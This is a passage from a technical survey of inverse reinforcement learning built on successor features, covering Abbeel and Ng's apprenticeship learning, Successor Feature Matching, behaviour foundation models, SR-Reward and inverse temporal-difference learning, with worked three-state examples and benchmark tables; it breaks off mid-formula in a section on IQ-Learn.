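Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does this in rounds, keeping a list of policies that starts with an arbitrary one. In each round it finds the w under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, finds the best policy for that w by ordinary reinforcement learning, and adds that policy to the list. It stops when the margin is no more than ε. Finding w is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest gap. A simpler version skips this optimisation and sets w to the difference between ψ_E and a running approximation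 to it. On grids of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, the simpler version converged slightly faster.

Suppose the expert in the three-state world goes left 99% of the time, so that ψ_E = (1, 8.91, 0.09), and the first policy on the list tosses a fair coin, which gives (1, 4.5, 4.5). The difference between these vectors points along (0, 1, −1), and the best policy for those weights always goes left, which gives (1, 9, 0). No weights now make the expert better than both policies, so the algorithm stops. To match the expert, the learner picks one of the two policies at the start of each run, choosing the coin-tosser with probability 0.02. This reproduces ψ_E exactly, but the algorithm has not found any weights that explain the expert's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng say that their method need not recover the expert's reward, and that its guarantee depends only on matching the features.

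They also show that, with k features, 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the expert's return with probability 1 − δ. In the three-state world, this formula gives about 2,900 demonstrations for coming within 1 of the expert's return with 95% confidence, even though one is enough when the expert always goes left. The number is so large because the formula has to hold for even the noisiest expert and the least convenient reward. Researchers now routinely test imitation methods with a single demonstration.

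### Learning from recordings alone

The algorithm needs the successor features of every policy on its list. These are usually estimated by running each policy and counting the features it encounters, but a hospital can't try out arbitrary treatment policies on patients. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) instead estimates successor features from a fixed set of expert recordings. It trains a neural network by TD learning, taking each state, action and next state from the recordings and the next action from the candidate policy.

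This works only if the candidate behaves much like the expert. If it would choose an action the expert never took, the recordings don't include what follows, and the network has to extrapolate. Lee and colleagues therefore started from a policy that already imitated the expert. They trained a second network to predict the expert's next action and the next state, used its action predictions as the first candidate, and took its hidden layers as the base features.

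The main test used the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The task was to choose among five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, given 46 measurements at each four-hour step. On patients held out from training, the policy for the recovered reward chose the clinicians' dose level 79% of the time, compared with 39% and 36% for two older methods using the same features and starting policy. But the starting policy alone scored 80%, and the newer method did not converge without it. The recovered reward could therefore reproduce a good imitator's choices, which the older methods failed to do, but the experiment doesn't show that learning a reward improved the imitation.

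It also does not show that the recovered reward is the clinicians' own. The reward penalised giving no drug to patients with low blood pressure, a high heart rate or a low platelet count, and favoured high doses for them, which clinical experts found sensible. However, the reward could depend directly on the action, and its features came from a network trained to predict that action. A reward equal to the logarithm of the clinicians' action probabilities would show the same pattern, whatever the clinicians were trying to achieve.

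### Successor Feature Matching

Abbeel and Ng's method solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. Many later methods keep the game but replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Training the learner and this network against each other takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. The worst-case weights for any learner point along ψ_E − ψ_π, so *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses this known solution instead of training an opponent.

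The method first calculates the expert's average successor features, ψ_E, from the usual discounted feature counts of the demonstrations. The learner acts in the environment, stores its experience in a buffer, and uses TD learning to train a network that predicts its own successor features, ψ(s, a).

The learner's average from the starting states is harder to estimate. Averaging over recorded runs gives a very noisy result when γ is close to 1. Jain and colleagues use an identity that holds for any function f of the state along any trajectory:

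f(s₀) = Σₜ γ^t [ f(sₜ) − γf(sₜ₊₁) ].

Every term except f(s₀) cancels, as in potential shaping. If f(s) is the learner's ψ averaged over its actions in s, every stored transition helps estimate ψ_π, even one produced by an earlier version of the policy. For example, a coin-tossing learner may have a stored run that went from Start to Trap. The first transition contributes (1, 4.5, 4.5) − 0.9 × (0, 0, 10) = (1, 4.5, −4.5). Each later transition, from Trap to Trap, contributes (0, 0, 1) before discounting, and together they contribute (0, 0, 9) after discounting. The total is (1, 4.5, 4.5), which is correct even though this run never reached Goal. The identity holds only if the transition at step t is weighted by γ^t.

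Subtracting the two averages gives what Jain and colleagues call the witness:

w = ψ_E − ψ_π.

Up to its length, this is the weight vector that most clearly separates the expert from the current learner. The learner treats φ·w as its reward for the moment. It already has an estimate of ψ, so the value of each action is simply ψ(s, a)·w and no separate value network is needed. The policy then takes a small step along

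w · E[ ∇log π(a | s) ψ(s, a) ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. This makes an action more likely if its successor features point along the witness. The algorithm then recomputes the witness and repeats. With exact estimates, each step reduces the squared distance between ψ_E and ψ_π, so the two-sided game has become a single minimisation.

In the three-state world, an expert that always goes left has ψ_E = (1, 9, 0), and a learner that chooses at random has ψ_π = (1, 4.5, 4.5). The witness, ψ_E − ψ_π = (0, 4.5, −4.5), serves as a temporary reward. Under it, going left has a value of 40.5 and going right has a value of −40.5, so the learner shifts towards left. Once the learner goes left 90% of the time, the witness is (0, 0.9, −0.9) and the two values are 8.1 and −8.1. When the learner always goes left, the witness is zero and every action has the same value.

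None of these steps requires the expert's actions if the base features depend only on the state. For a move from Start to Goal, ψ_E is the same whether or not the recording labels the action "left". The policy step needs only the learner's own actions. Demonstrations can therefore come from video, motion capture, or a person moving a robot's limbs by hand, where the recording contains no commands for the learner to copy.

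### What the witness tells about the expert

In the three-state world, the witness happens to point along the only direction that the demonstrations identify. With more states, its direction depends on the learner's current mistakes. If we restore the third exit, to Swamp, and order the features Start, Goal, Trap, Swamp, the expert has ψ_E = (1, 9, 0, 0) because it always goes left. A learner that goes to Goal half the time and to Swamp the other half has the witness (0, 4.5, 0, −4.5), which gives Trap a higher reward than Swamp. If the learner's mistakes led to Trap instead, the witness would give Swamp the higher reward, but the expert's behaviour supports neither ranking.

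The witness can even reward the opposite of what the expert wants. If the expert goes left 99% of the time and the learner always goes left, the difference is (0, −0.09, 0.09), which rewards being in Trap. This reward is still useful for training, because the learner needs to go right slightly more often to match the expert.

Jain and colleagues also train the base features while the policy is learning, so the meaning of each weight shifts during training. The witness disappears when the agent's successor features match the expert's perfectly. The method therefore produces a policy but no fixed reward that another agent could maximise in a different environment. Jain and colleagues describe this as an advantage because the method "does not require learning an explicit reward function", and it is an advantage for imitation in the same environment.

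### How well it imitates

Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which a two-legged cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot run, walk, jump, stand or flip. The expert on each task was an agent trained on the true reward. The learner saw one demonstration without actions and then practised for a million steps. Over ten random seeds per task, its mean return was 16% higher than its competitors', with returns scaled between a random policy's and the expert's. It did best on six tasks, but methods that train an opponent did better on the other four, including cheetah running, where one of them averaged 782 against the learner's 649.

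Copying the expert's actions by supervised learning failed almost completely, with a return of 35 on the walker's walking task against 917 for feature matching. If the copied policy drifts into an unfamiliar state, a single demonstration doesn't show it how to recover. Feature matching was also less sensitive to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. With a weaker algorithm, its return on the four-legged robot's running task was 706, while two of the opponent-based methods scored 107 and 94.

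Jain and colleagues implemented those two competing methods themselves, which may explain part of the difference. An earlier workshop abstract on the method, *Revisiting Successor Features for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described its results only as "comparable performance". The later experiments are good evidence that matching successor features can compete with adversarial training. However, they measure return on the expert's own task in the expert's own environment, where a learner can do well by matching the expert's features without learning anything more about the expert's reward.

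The choice of features mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. The comparison covered six ways of producing them:

- Random features come from a neural network that is never trained.
- Autoencoder features compress the state so that a second network can reconstruct it.
- Inverse-dynamics features let a network work out which action led from one state to the next.
- Forward-dynamics features let a network predict the next state from the current features and the action.
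- Hilbert features place states so that the distance between them reflects the number of steps needed to travel from one to the other.
- Adversarial features exaggerate the differences between the learner's states and the expert's.

The table averages the reported returns over the tasks for each body. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Base features | Cheetah (2 tasks) | Four-legged robot (4 tasks) | Walker (4 tasks) | All 10 tasks |
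|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |
| Adversarial | 593 | 781 | 750 | 731 |
| Autoencoder | 762 | 639 | 747 | 707 |
| Inverse dynamics | 765 | 155 | 850 | 555 |
| Random | 654 | 605 | 452 | 553 |
| Hilbert | 681 | 210 | 786 | 534 |

Forward-dynamics features had the highest average and came first on five tasks. Inverse-dynamics features were slightly better on the walker but nearly useless on the four-legged robot, and Jain and colleagues suspect that they are hard to learn for such a complicated body. The overall pattern fits the proof, in which matching protects the learner only under rewards that the features can express. No one can check in advance that the expert's reward is one of them. Features that predict what happens next may be more likely to include speed and posture, which these tasks reward, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

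### Inferring a task from one demonstration

Successor Feature Matching trains from scratch for each new expert, which takes about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. With a behaviour foundation model, most of the training happens in advance. Its designers train it once on exploratory data from an environment, without rewards or demonstrations, so that it contains a family of policies π_z. The index z is a vector of perhaps 50 or 100 numbers, and each policy is roughly optimal for the reward that its z encodes. Imitating an expert then means finding a suitable z.

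Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, used forward–backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. The model approximates the successor measure, the counterpart of the SR for continuous states. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of model, gives the link to successor features: adding up φ over future states, weighted by the successor measure, gives ψ. In a world with finitely many states, the approximation is

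M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′, the "forward" vector F summarises where the agent is going, and the "backward" vector B describes the state it may reach. Multiplying by a reward and adding over states gives the action values:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·z_r, where z_r = Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′).

Training makes π_z choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. If the approximation is exact, setting z = z_r therefore gives an optimal policy for r. Computing the policy for any new reward requires a weighted average of B but no further reinforcement learning.

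Demonstrations come without a reward, so Pirotta and colleagues supply one. Their quickest method pays for each state in proportion to how much more common it is in the demonstration than in the training data, r(s) = ρ_E(s)/ρ(s). The ρ(s) cancels in the formula for z_r, leaving the average of B over the expert's states:

z = average of B(s) over the states in the demonstration.

The model can compute this in seconds. The order of the states does not affect the result, which caused no problems in the experiments because each state included speeds as well as positions.

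They also tried feature matching within the model, using gradient descent to adjust z until the successor features of π_z match the discounted features that follow each state in the demonstration. Matching them state by state is stricter than matching a single average. Suppose there are two states and the agent is equally likely to start in either. A policy that always switches states and one that always stays put spend the same time in each state on average, but from any given start they divide their time between the states differently.

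The tests covered 21 tasks in four simulated environments, with one demonstration per task. The score is the learner's return as a percentage of the expert's, and the times exclude pre-training.

| Method | Average score | Time per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions, trained from scratch | 30.9% | 3 h 14 min |
| Best method trained from scratch | 70.0% | 7 h 3 min |
| Pre-trained: average of B over the expert's states | 68.8% | under 5 s |
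| Pre-trained: the z that makes the expert's actions likeliest | 68.2% | 1 min |
| Pre-trained: feature matching | 50.9% | 3 min |
| Pre-trained: chasing states ahead in the demonstration | 76.6% | under 5 s |

Averaging B scored almost as well as the best method trained from scratch and took a tiny fraction of the time. Feature matching, which has the strongest theoretical justification, did worst of the four pre-trained methods in the table. The method with the highest score changes z at every step to reach the state ten steps ahead in the demonstration. It copies one recorded path and may not be able to continue past the end, so it doesn't infer a single task or a reusable policy.

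The pre-trained methods improved little with more demonstrations, while copying from scratch improved from 30.9% with one demonstration to 76.0% with 100. Pirotta and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the pre-trained model, which can keep the learner below the expert's level even with unlimited demonstrations. When they changed the starting states so that the expert was already walking when the recording began but the learner had to get into position first, the pre-trained methods lost between 2% and 22% of their scores.

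The task vector is closer to a recovered reward than the witness is, because it stays fixed after inference and corresponds to a definite reward over states. But the quickest method builds that reward into its calculation. In the three-state world, it rewards only Goal, if the count begins after the first step. This is correct for an expert that wants to reach Goal, but an expert that only wants to avoid Trap would produce the same recording and therefore the same vector. If the expert had to go through a long corridor to reach Goal, the method would also reward time in the corridor. Choosing the z that makes the expert's actions most likely comes closer to IRL, since it looks for a reward that would explain the expert's choices. Inverse temporal-difference learning does the same without a ready-made family of policies.

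Later work has extended the models and changed how they infer tasks. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body and was trained using motion-capture recordings without actions. A user can give it a movement to follow, a pose to reach or a reward to maximise, and it performs competitively with methods built for a single task. Pirotta and colleagues had suggested fine-tuning to correct errors in the pre-trained model. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of improving a policy quickly after the model's first inference.

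Features are still a weak point. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) also uses r = φ·z and notes that such models depend heavily on φ. It learns the features by predicting how a compressed version of the state will change, then holds them fixed while training ψ. These features are similar to the forward-dynamics features that did best in Successor Feature Matching.

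Other researchers keep the pre-trained model fixed and look for a better z. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) optimises the inferred vector while leaving the features, successor measure and policies unchanged. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) infers z from demonstrations by minimising the difference between the learner's policy and the expert's. It studies the case where the environment no longer behaves as it did in the training data. A forward–backward model is vulnerable to such a change because F, like ψ, depends on the old dynamics.

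## Using the size of the successor representation as a reward

Successor Feature Matching does not produce a reward that can be used once the learner has matched the expert. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) proposed one that remains usable after training. A neural network learns this reward from the demonstrations alone and can then compute it for any state and action. Azad and colleagues designed it for offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions without acting in the environment. Offline algorithms need a reward for every transition, and demonstrations seldom include one. SR-Reward rewards the learner for doing what the expert did often, and it uses the length of the expert's successor feature vector to measure how often the expert did it.

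### Computing the reward

An encoder network turns the state s into a vector e(s) of non-negative features that add up to 1. Appending the action, which for a robot is a list of motor commands, gives the base features φ(s, a) = (e(s), a). A second network takes these and predicts the expert's successor features ψ(s, a), which Azad and colleagues call the SR. The reward is the length of this vector, also known as its l2 norm:

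r(s, a) = ‖ψ(s, a)‖₂ = √(ψ₁² + ψ₂² + …).

The training data are the expert's transitions, each with the expert's next action added: (s, a, s′, a′). The networks minimise the sum of four losses:

- The Bellman loss, ‖φ(s, a) + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)‖², is the usual TD error for successor features.
- The prediction loss, ‖e(s′) − ê(s′)‖², compares the next state's features with a guess ê(s′) that a third network makes from e(s) and a. It helps the encoder to learn useful features.
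- The magnitude loss, max(r(s, a) − 1, 0)², discourages rewards above 1, which made training more stable.
- The negative-sampling loss, (r(s̃, ã) − α r(s, a))², lowers the reward for a perturbed copy (s̃, ã) of the expert's state and action.

The last loss is there because a network that has seen only expert data can output anything for other actions, and the learner would favour any action that the network happened to overrate. Negative sampling adds Gaussian noise to the expert's state and action and trains the network to give the result only a fraction α of the original reward:

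α = exp( −‖φ(s, a) − φ(s̃, ã)‖₂ / σ² ).

The fraction shrinks as the noise moves the features and the action further away, and σ controls how fast. For robot hands and arms, Azad and colleagues set σ to 0.3, so a perturbed pair at a distance of 0.1 gets 33% of the reward and one at 0.3 gets 4%. For walking and running tasks, they set σ to 3, so a pair at a distance of 1 gets 89%.

The reward networks train alone for 10,000 steps and then alongside the offline algorithm. That algorithm receives the expert's transitions and the perturbed copies, each with its computed reward. The learner's policy does not affect the reward, so the method avoids the instability of adversarial training.

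### Whether the norm counts visits

Azad and colleagues justify the norm by citing a result from Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2018), in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*. Machado and colleagues encouraged agents to explore by giving them a bonus of one over the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute entries) of the current state's row of the SR. The agent starts with an SR of all zeros and updates it as it learns, so rarely visited states have small rows and get a large bonus. In RiverSwim, a standard test with six states in which the large reward is hard to reach, the bonus raised the average total reward from about 25,000 to 1.2 million. The l2 norm worked about as well. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the norm of a related matrix for the same purpose.

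In both papers, the norm reflects visits only while the agent is still learning the SR. Under the TD rule with a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the Goal row in the three-state world has a norm of 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) after n steps from Goal to Goal. That is 0.96 after 10 steps, 6.3 after 100 and practically 10 after 1,000, where it stays. Machado and colleagues point out that the l1 norm ends up the same for every state. This suits an exploration bonus, which should stop affecting behaviour once the agent knows its surroundings, but a reward for imitation has to keep differing between states.

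Their theorem concerns a simplified SR, in which an imaginary extra transition out of each state lowers the estimated probabilities to n(s, s′)/(n(s) + 1), where n counts the observed visits and transitions. It proves that

1 + γ − γ/(n(s) + 1) ≤ l1 norm ≤ 1 + γ − γ/(n(s) + 1) + γ²/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the theorem's two bounds on the norm are 8.1 apart, and the visit count shifts them by at most 0.9, so a norm of 5 is compatible with any number of visits. Machado and colleagues offer the theorem as intuition. Their better evidence is the RiverSwim experiment, in which the norm grew with the number of visits.

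The three-state world shows what happens once the SR is exact. Neither paper contains this calculation. It assumes one-hot state features, no appended actions and an expert that always goes left.

| State | Discounted visits by the expert, from Start | l1 norm of the state's row | l2 norm of the state's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10 | 9.06 |
| Goal | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Trap | 0 | 10 | 10 |

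The l1 norm is the row sum, so it is the same everywhere. The l2 norm gives Goal and Trap equal rewards, although the expert never enters Trap. The two actions at Start, with rows (1, 9, 0) and (1, 0, 9), also have the same l2 norm, √82 ≈ 9.06, so an agent that maximised this reward would have no reason to go left.

Azad and colleagues correctly show in an appendix that averaging a column of the SR over the usual starting states gives the expert's discounted visit count for that column's state. Their reward instead uses the state's row, which describes where the agent goes from that state rather than how often it reaches it.

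Because the sum of the row is fixed, its l2 norm measures how concentrated the future visits are, and is largest when the agent stays in one state forever. If an expert runs through a cycle of ten states, the norm at each state is about 3.3, so the exact reward would be three times as large for standing still. Learned features can reduce this difference, since the states in a running cycle may share many of them. They do not restore the count, because the encoder's features also add up to 1 in every state, which fixes the sum of their successor features at 1/(1 − γ).

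Appending the action breaks the tie at Start, but which action is preferred depends on an arbitrary choice of codes. If the designer codes left as 1, right as 0 and the action in the absorbing states as 0, going left has a norm of √83 and going right √82. Swapping the codes for left and right reverses the preference.

The preference for the expert's actions must therefore come mainly from training, in which Azad and colleagues use negative sampling to teach the network to give lower rewards to data that differs slightly from the expert's. One of their tests supports this. When they added noise to expert trajectories from a task in which a robot hand moves a ball, the total reward fell steeply with negative sampling but only modestly without it, even under heavy noise.

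The magnitude loss also makes an accurate SR unlikely. The experiments use 128 state features, the width of the encoder's last layer. With a discount factor of 0.99, an exact SR vector would have a length of at least 100/√128 ≈ 8.8, far above the soft limit of 1. The trained network is probably closer to a detector of familiar behaviour than to an accurate SR. Azad and colleagues describe their method as a continuous version of SQIL, an earlier method that gives a reward of 1 for the expert's transitions and 0 for the learner's.

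### Results on recorded data

A reward that detects familiarity may still train a good imitator. Azad and colleagues tested SR-Reward with two offline algorithms, f-DVL and SparseQL, on simulated tasks. They used four walking and running tasks and four robot-hand tasks from D4RL, and three tasks from ManiSkill2 in which a robot arm picks up a cube, stacks cubes or turns a tap. The ManiSkill2 recordings have no rewards, so the only comparison there is with behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning. The table gives averages over five random seeds, on a scale where 100 is roughly the expert's level.

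| Task | Behavioural cloning | f-DVL, true reward | f-DVL, SR-Reward | SparseQL, true reward | SparseQL, SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86.3 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 82.3 |
| Hopper | 108.7 | 110.7 | 108.3 | 110.3 | 109.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 104.9 | 104.7 | 103.8 | 106.2 | 106.0 |
| Walker2d | 71.4 | 84.4 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 74.5 |
| Door | 76.9 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 78.3 | 104.1 |
| Hammer | 114.3 | 90.5 | 111.5 | 71.3 | 117.2 |
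| Pen | 105.0 | 109.7 | 97.8 | 108.8 | 105.0 |
| Relocate | 93.2 | 92.4 | 88.2 | 80.7 | 90.9 |
| PickCube | 91.8 | – | 88.8 | – | 96.7 |
| StackCube | 51.4 | – | 70.7 | – | 71.0 |
| TurnFaucet | 20.3 | – | 35.4 | – | 51.6 |

SR-Reward did slightly worse than the true reward on all four walking and running tasks, though usually by less than the spread between seeds. It did much better on Hammer, scoring 117.2 against 71.3 for SparseQL trained on the true reward. Azad and colleagues take this as a sign that good rewards for complex tasks are hard to write by hand. But behavioural cloning scored 114.3 on Hammer without any reward, so the unusual result is the low score with the true reward. SparseQL may have had trouble learning from that reward.

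The SR-Reward runs also had the perturbed copies as extra training data. The true-reward runs presumably did not, since the true reward for a perturbed pair is unknown. The extra data could account for part of the difference.

All the scores are somewhat optimistic because of how Azad and colleagues chose the policies. Every 10,000 training steps, they ran the current policy 25 times in the environment. At the end, they kept the version with the highest average return and scored it on 50 fresh runs. A million training steps give about 100 versions to choose from, and this choice requires the true reward or a success signal, which a user of SR-Reward would not have.

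### How much the reward matters offline

On the eight D4RL tasks, the five columns average between 91 and 99, with behavioural cloning at 95. Azad and colleagues conclude from the walking and running tasks that their reward is as informative as the true one. But the scores would look much the same if the reward hardly mattered, and there is good evidence that it often hardly matters on data like these.

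In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 offline agents, many with rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true reward. On the expert recordings for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, all five algorithms reached the expert's level with each of these wrong rewards, because offline algorithms avoid actions whose consequences the data do not show. If every recording from Start goes left, a learner that is cautious enough also goes left, even when the reward favours Trap.

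The results varied more elsewhere. On the expert recordings for Hopper, wrong rewards lowered the scores of IQL, an algorithm on which f-DVL and SparseQL build, so SR-Reward's high score there may be slightly more informative than its high score on HalfCheetah. Wrong rewards usually lowered scores clearly when the recordings mixed good and bad behaviour. On mixtures of expert and mediocre recordings, SR-Reward performed about as well as the true reward. This result is more informative than the main comparison, although Azad and colleagues describe behavioural cloning as performing similarly there too.

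Li and colleagues recommend training with deliberately wrong rewards as a control. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) does this with a zero reward on every task, and notes that the reward has little effect on what offline algorithms learn when all the data come from experts. Azad and colleagues report no such control.

The best results for SR-Reward are on the harder ManiSkill2 tasks, especially TurnFaucet, where SparseQL scored 51.6 compared with 20.3 for behavioural cloning. Even these results don't show that the reward was informative, because Li and colleagues found that offline algorithms with wrong rewards could beat behavioural cloning on several robot-arm tasks. However, negative sampling helped more on the harder tasks, so either the shape of the reward or the extra perturbed data made some difference.

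### Away from the demonstrations

An agent that acts in the environment while it learns depends much more on the reward, since it can try actions that no recording contains. In one test of such an agent, Azad and colleagues trained SR-Reward on recordings of HalfCheetah, then used it to train the agent by trial and error for a million steps. The agent did markedly worse than one trained on the true reward, although agents trained offline with the two rewards had scored almost equally on the same task.

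They had expected this, because negative sampling lowers the reward only near the demonstrations, and further away the network may give high rewards to behaviour unrelated to the expert's. They also acknowledge that training treats good and bad demonstrations alike, so if most of the recordings went to Trap, the method would learn to reward going to Trap. Nor, they acknowledge, is there a theory of when a learner that maximises this reward will converge, or of why the l2 norm is the right way to reduce the vector to a number.

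None of the SR-Reward tests changes the goal or the dynamics. The ManiSkill2 tasks vary the positions of objects and targets, but so do the demonstrations. The trial-and-error test uses the original HalfCheetah task. SR-Reward has no preference vector that a user could replace for a new goal. If someone swapped the exits at Start, the reward would probably still favour going left, because that would still be the familiar action.

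### Simpler measures of familiarity

Researchers have since obtained similar rewards without successor features. Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, train one network to reproduce the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on the expert's transitions. The reward for any other transition is minus the squared difference between the two outputs. This difference is small for transitions similar to the expert's and usually larger for others. On D4RL, offline learners using this reward were competitive with learners that had the true reward.

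Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, used a reward equal to minus the distance from the agent's state to the nearest state in a single demonstration. On HalfCheetah data that mix expert and mediocre behaviour, an offline learner with this reward scored 88.7, compared with 91.2 for the true reward and 56.0 for behavioural cloning. The reward clearly helped there, without any predictions about the future. When the agent had to learn by trial and error, however, it made little or no progress with rewards that ignored the order of the expert's states, but it did learn when the reward compared each of the agent's states with the part of the demonstration at the same stage. SR-Reward doesn't track the agent's progress through the demonstration, which may be another reason it did poorly outside the offline setting.

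Azad and Boedecker (2025), two members of the SR-Reward team, also tried a different approach in *Fill in the Blanks*. They note that rewards based on expert visit counts add complexity and computation. Their method keeps the environment's signal of success or failure and uses demonstrations only to set the agent's initial action values. A state k steps from success gets an initial value of γᵏ, which the agent then corrects through ordinary trial and error.

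## Recovering the expert's reward from its choice of actions

When an expert goes left but could have gone right, its choice shows which outcome it prefers. Methods based on visit counts miss this evidence because the counts record only where the expert went. In 2021, Filos and colleagues proposed inverse temporal-difference (ITD) learning, which infers an explicit reward function from the expert's choices.

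The motivating example is traffic, where a self-driving car can watch many other drivers who share the road but differ in destination, preferred speed and lane. The method takes recordings of states and actions, without rewards, from several such agents, and each recording is labelled with the agent that produced it. It learns base features φ shared by all the agents, and a preference vector w_k and successor features ψ_k for each agent k.

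### Running the Bellman equation backwards

Ordinary TD learning begins with known base features and finds the successor features that agree with them. ITD finds the successor features first, by asking what values would explain the agent's choices. It assumes that each agent is soft-optimal, with action probabilities proportional to exp(ψ_k(s, a)·w_k), and adjusts ψ_k and w_k to minimise the behavioural cloning loss

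L_BC = −E[ log( exp(ψ_k(s, a)·w_k) / Σ_b exp(ψ_k(s, b)·w_k) ) ],

where the average runs over the agent's recorded states and actions. This is a standard classifier, except that the score of each action must have the form ψ·w. Klein and colleagues had built a similar classifier, SCIRL, which Arora and Doshi describe in their survey. The designer of a SCIRL system chooses the base features, so once the expert's successor features have been estimated, only w is left to learn. In ITD, φ, ψ and w are all unknown.

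The Bellman equation then gives the base features. If ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γE[ψ(s′, a′)], then φ is whatever remains of ψ after subtracting the discounted ψ of the next step. ITD trains a network for φ by minimising

L_ITD = E[ ‖ψ_k(s, a) − φ(s, a) − γψ̄_k(s′, a′)‖ ]

over recorded pairs of consecutive steps. The bar means that training treats this term as a constant. The loss adjusts ψ_k as well as φ, and in practice the algorithm alternates between small steps on the two losses. Agent k's reward is then r_k = φ·w_k. Filos and colleagues also penalise the absolute size of the weights, so that each agent's goal depends on few features. The penalty made the number of features less critical but hardly changed the overall performance.

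With only one expert, there is no need to separate features from preferences. The learner can use a single feature and set w to 1, so that ψ is simply the action value Q and φ is the reward. The behavioural cloning loss finds a Q whose softmax matches the expert's choices, and the ITD loss turns it into a reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[Q(s′, a′)].

The expert goes left from Start 99% of the time, so the classifier fits its choices when Q(Start, left) exceeds Q(Start, right) by 4.6. The expert's choices don't constrain the values of Goal and Trap, because an agent with only one available action takes it whatever its value. The table gives three solutions that all match the expert's choice probabilities exactly and reduce the ITD loss to zero.

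| Solution | Q(Start, left) | Q(Start, right) | Q(Goal) | Q(Trap) | r(Start, left) | r(Start, right) | r(Goal) | r(Trap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| B | −0.01 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.6 | −9 | 0 | 1 |

Solution A has the same form as the true reward. Solution B is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Under solution C, Trap gives a reward of 1 on every step and Goal gives none, but the agent avoids Trap because entering it carries a penalty of 9. Neither loss distinguishes between the three solutions, so which one the algorithm returns depends on the networks' starting values and the course of training.

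### What the theorem covers

Filos and colleagues prove that ITD can do no worse than this. Adding any function F(s) to all the action values in a state leaves the softmax unchanged, so the behavioural cloning loss determines Q only up to F and the temperature α. Putting Q/α + F into the backwards Bellman equation gives

r(s, a) = r_E(s, a)/α + F(s) − γE[F(s′)],

where r_E is the expert's reward. The extra terms are potential shaping, with −F as the potential, so they don't affect which policy is best in the same environment.

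Watching more agents doesn't remove F, even though they all have to share one φ. Suppose we choose a vector G(s) for each state, then add G(s) − γE[G(s′)] to φ(s, a) and G(s) to every agent's ψ(s, a). All of agent k's action scores in a state then change by the same amount, G(s)·w_k, so the predicted choices stay the same, and the Bellman equation still holds. This works for any number of agents in the same environment.

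The proof assumes the ITD loss is exactly zero, which is rarely possible. A soft-optimal expert varies its actions, so the same state and action can lead to several different next pairs (s′, a′), and one value of φ(s, a) can't match all of them. If the loss used squared distances, the best φ would be the average over the next pairs, and the theorem would hold for that average. With the unsquared distance in the formula above, the best single number is a median, which can differ from the average when the next values are skewed.

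The proof also assumes that the expert values actions by the ordinary return of its own policy, without the maximum-entropy model's bonus for random choices. If the real expert's values include that bonus, ITD's recovered reward for each action includes an extra γE[H(π(· | s′))], in units of the temperature. In the version of Trap with two useless buttons, this adds 0.9 × 0.69 ≈ 0.62 per step, although no action in the room gives any reward.

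A more practical gap is that the reward is never fitted to actions the expert doesn't take. The classifier gives these actions low values, but the ITD loss is computed only on recorded transitions, so it never converts those low values into low rewards. The network for φ has to extrapolate, which matters because an agent trained on the inferred reward will try these actions.

### Inverse soft-Q learning

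Other methods do without a separate network for the reward. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train one network for the soft action value Q and compute both the policy and the reward from it. The policy is the softmax of Q, and the reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b).

This differs from the one-expert case of ITD in using V(s′), which includes the bonus for randomness, where ITD uses the value of the action that the expert took next. For learning from recordings alone, one version of IQ-Learn minimises

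−E[ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] + (1/4c) E[ (Q(s, a) − γV(s′))² ],

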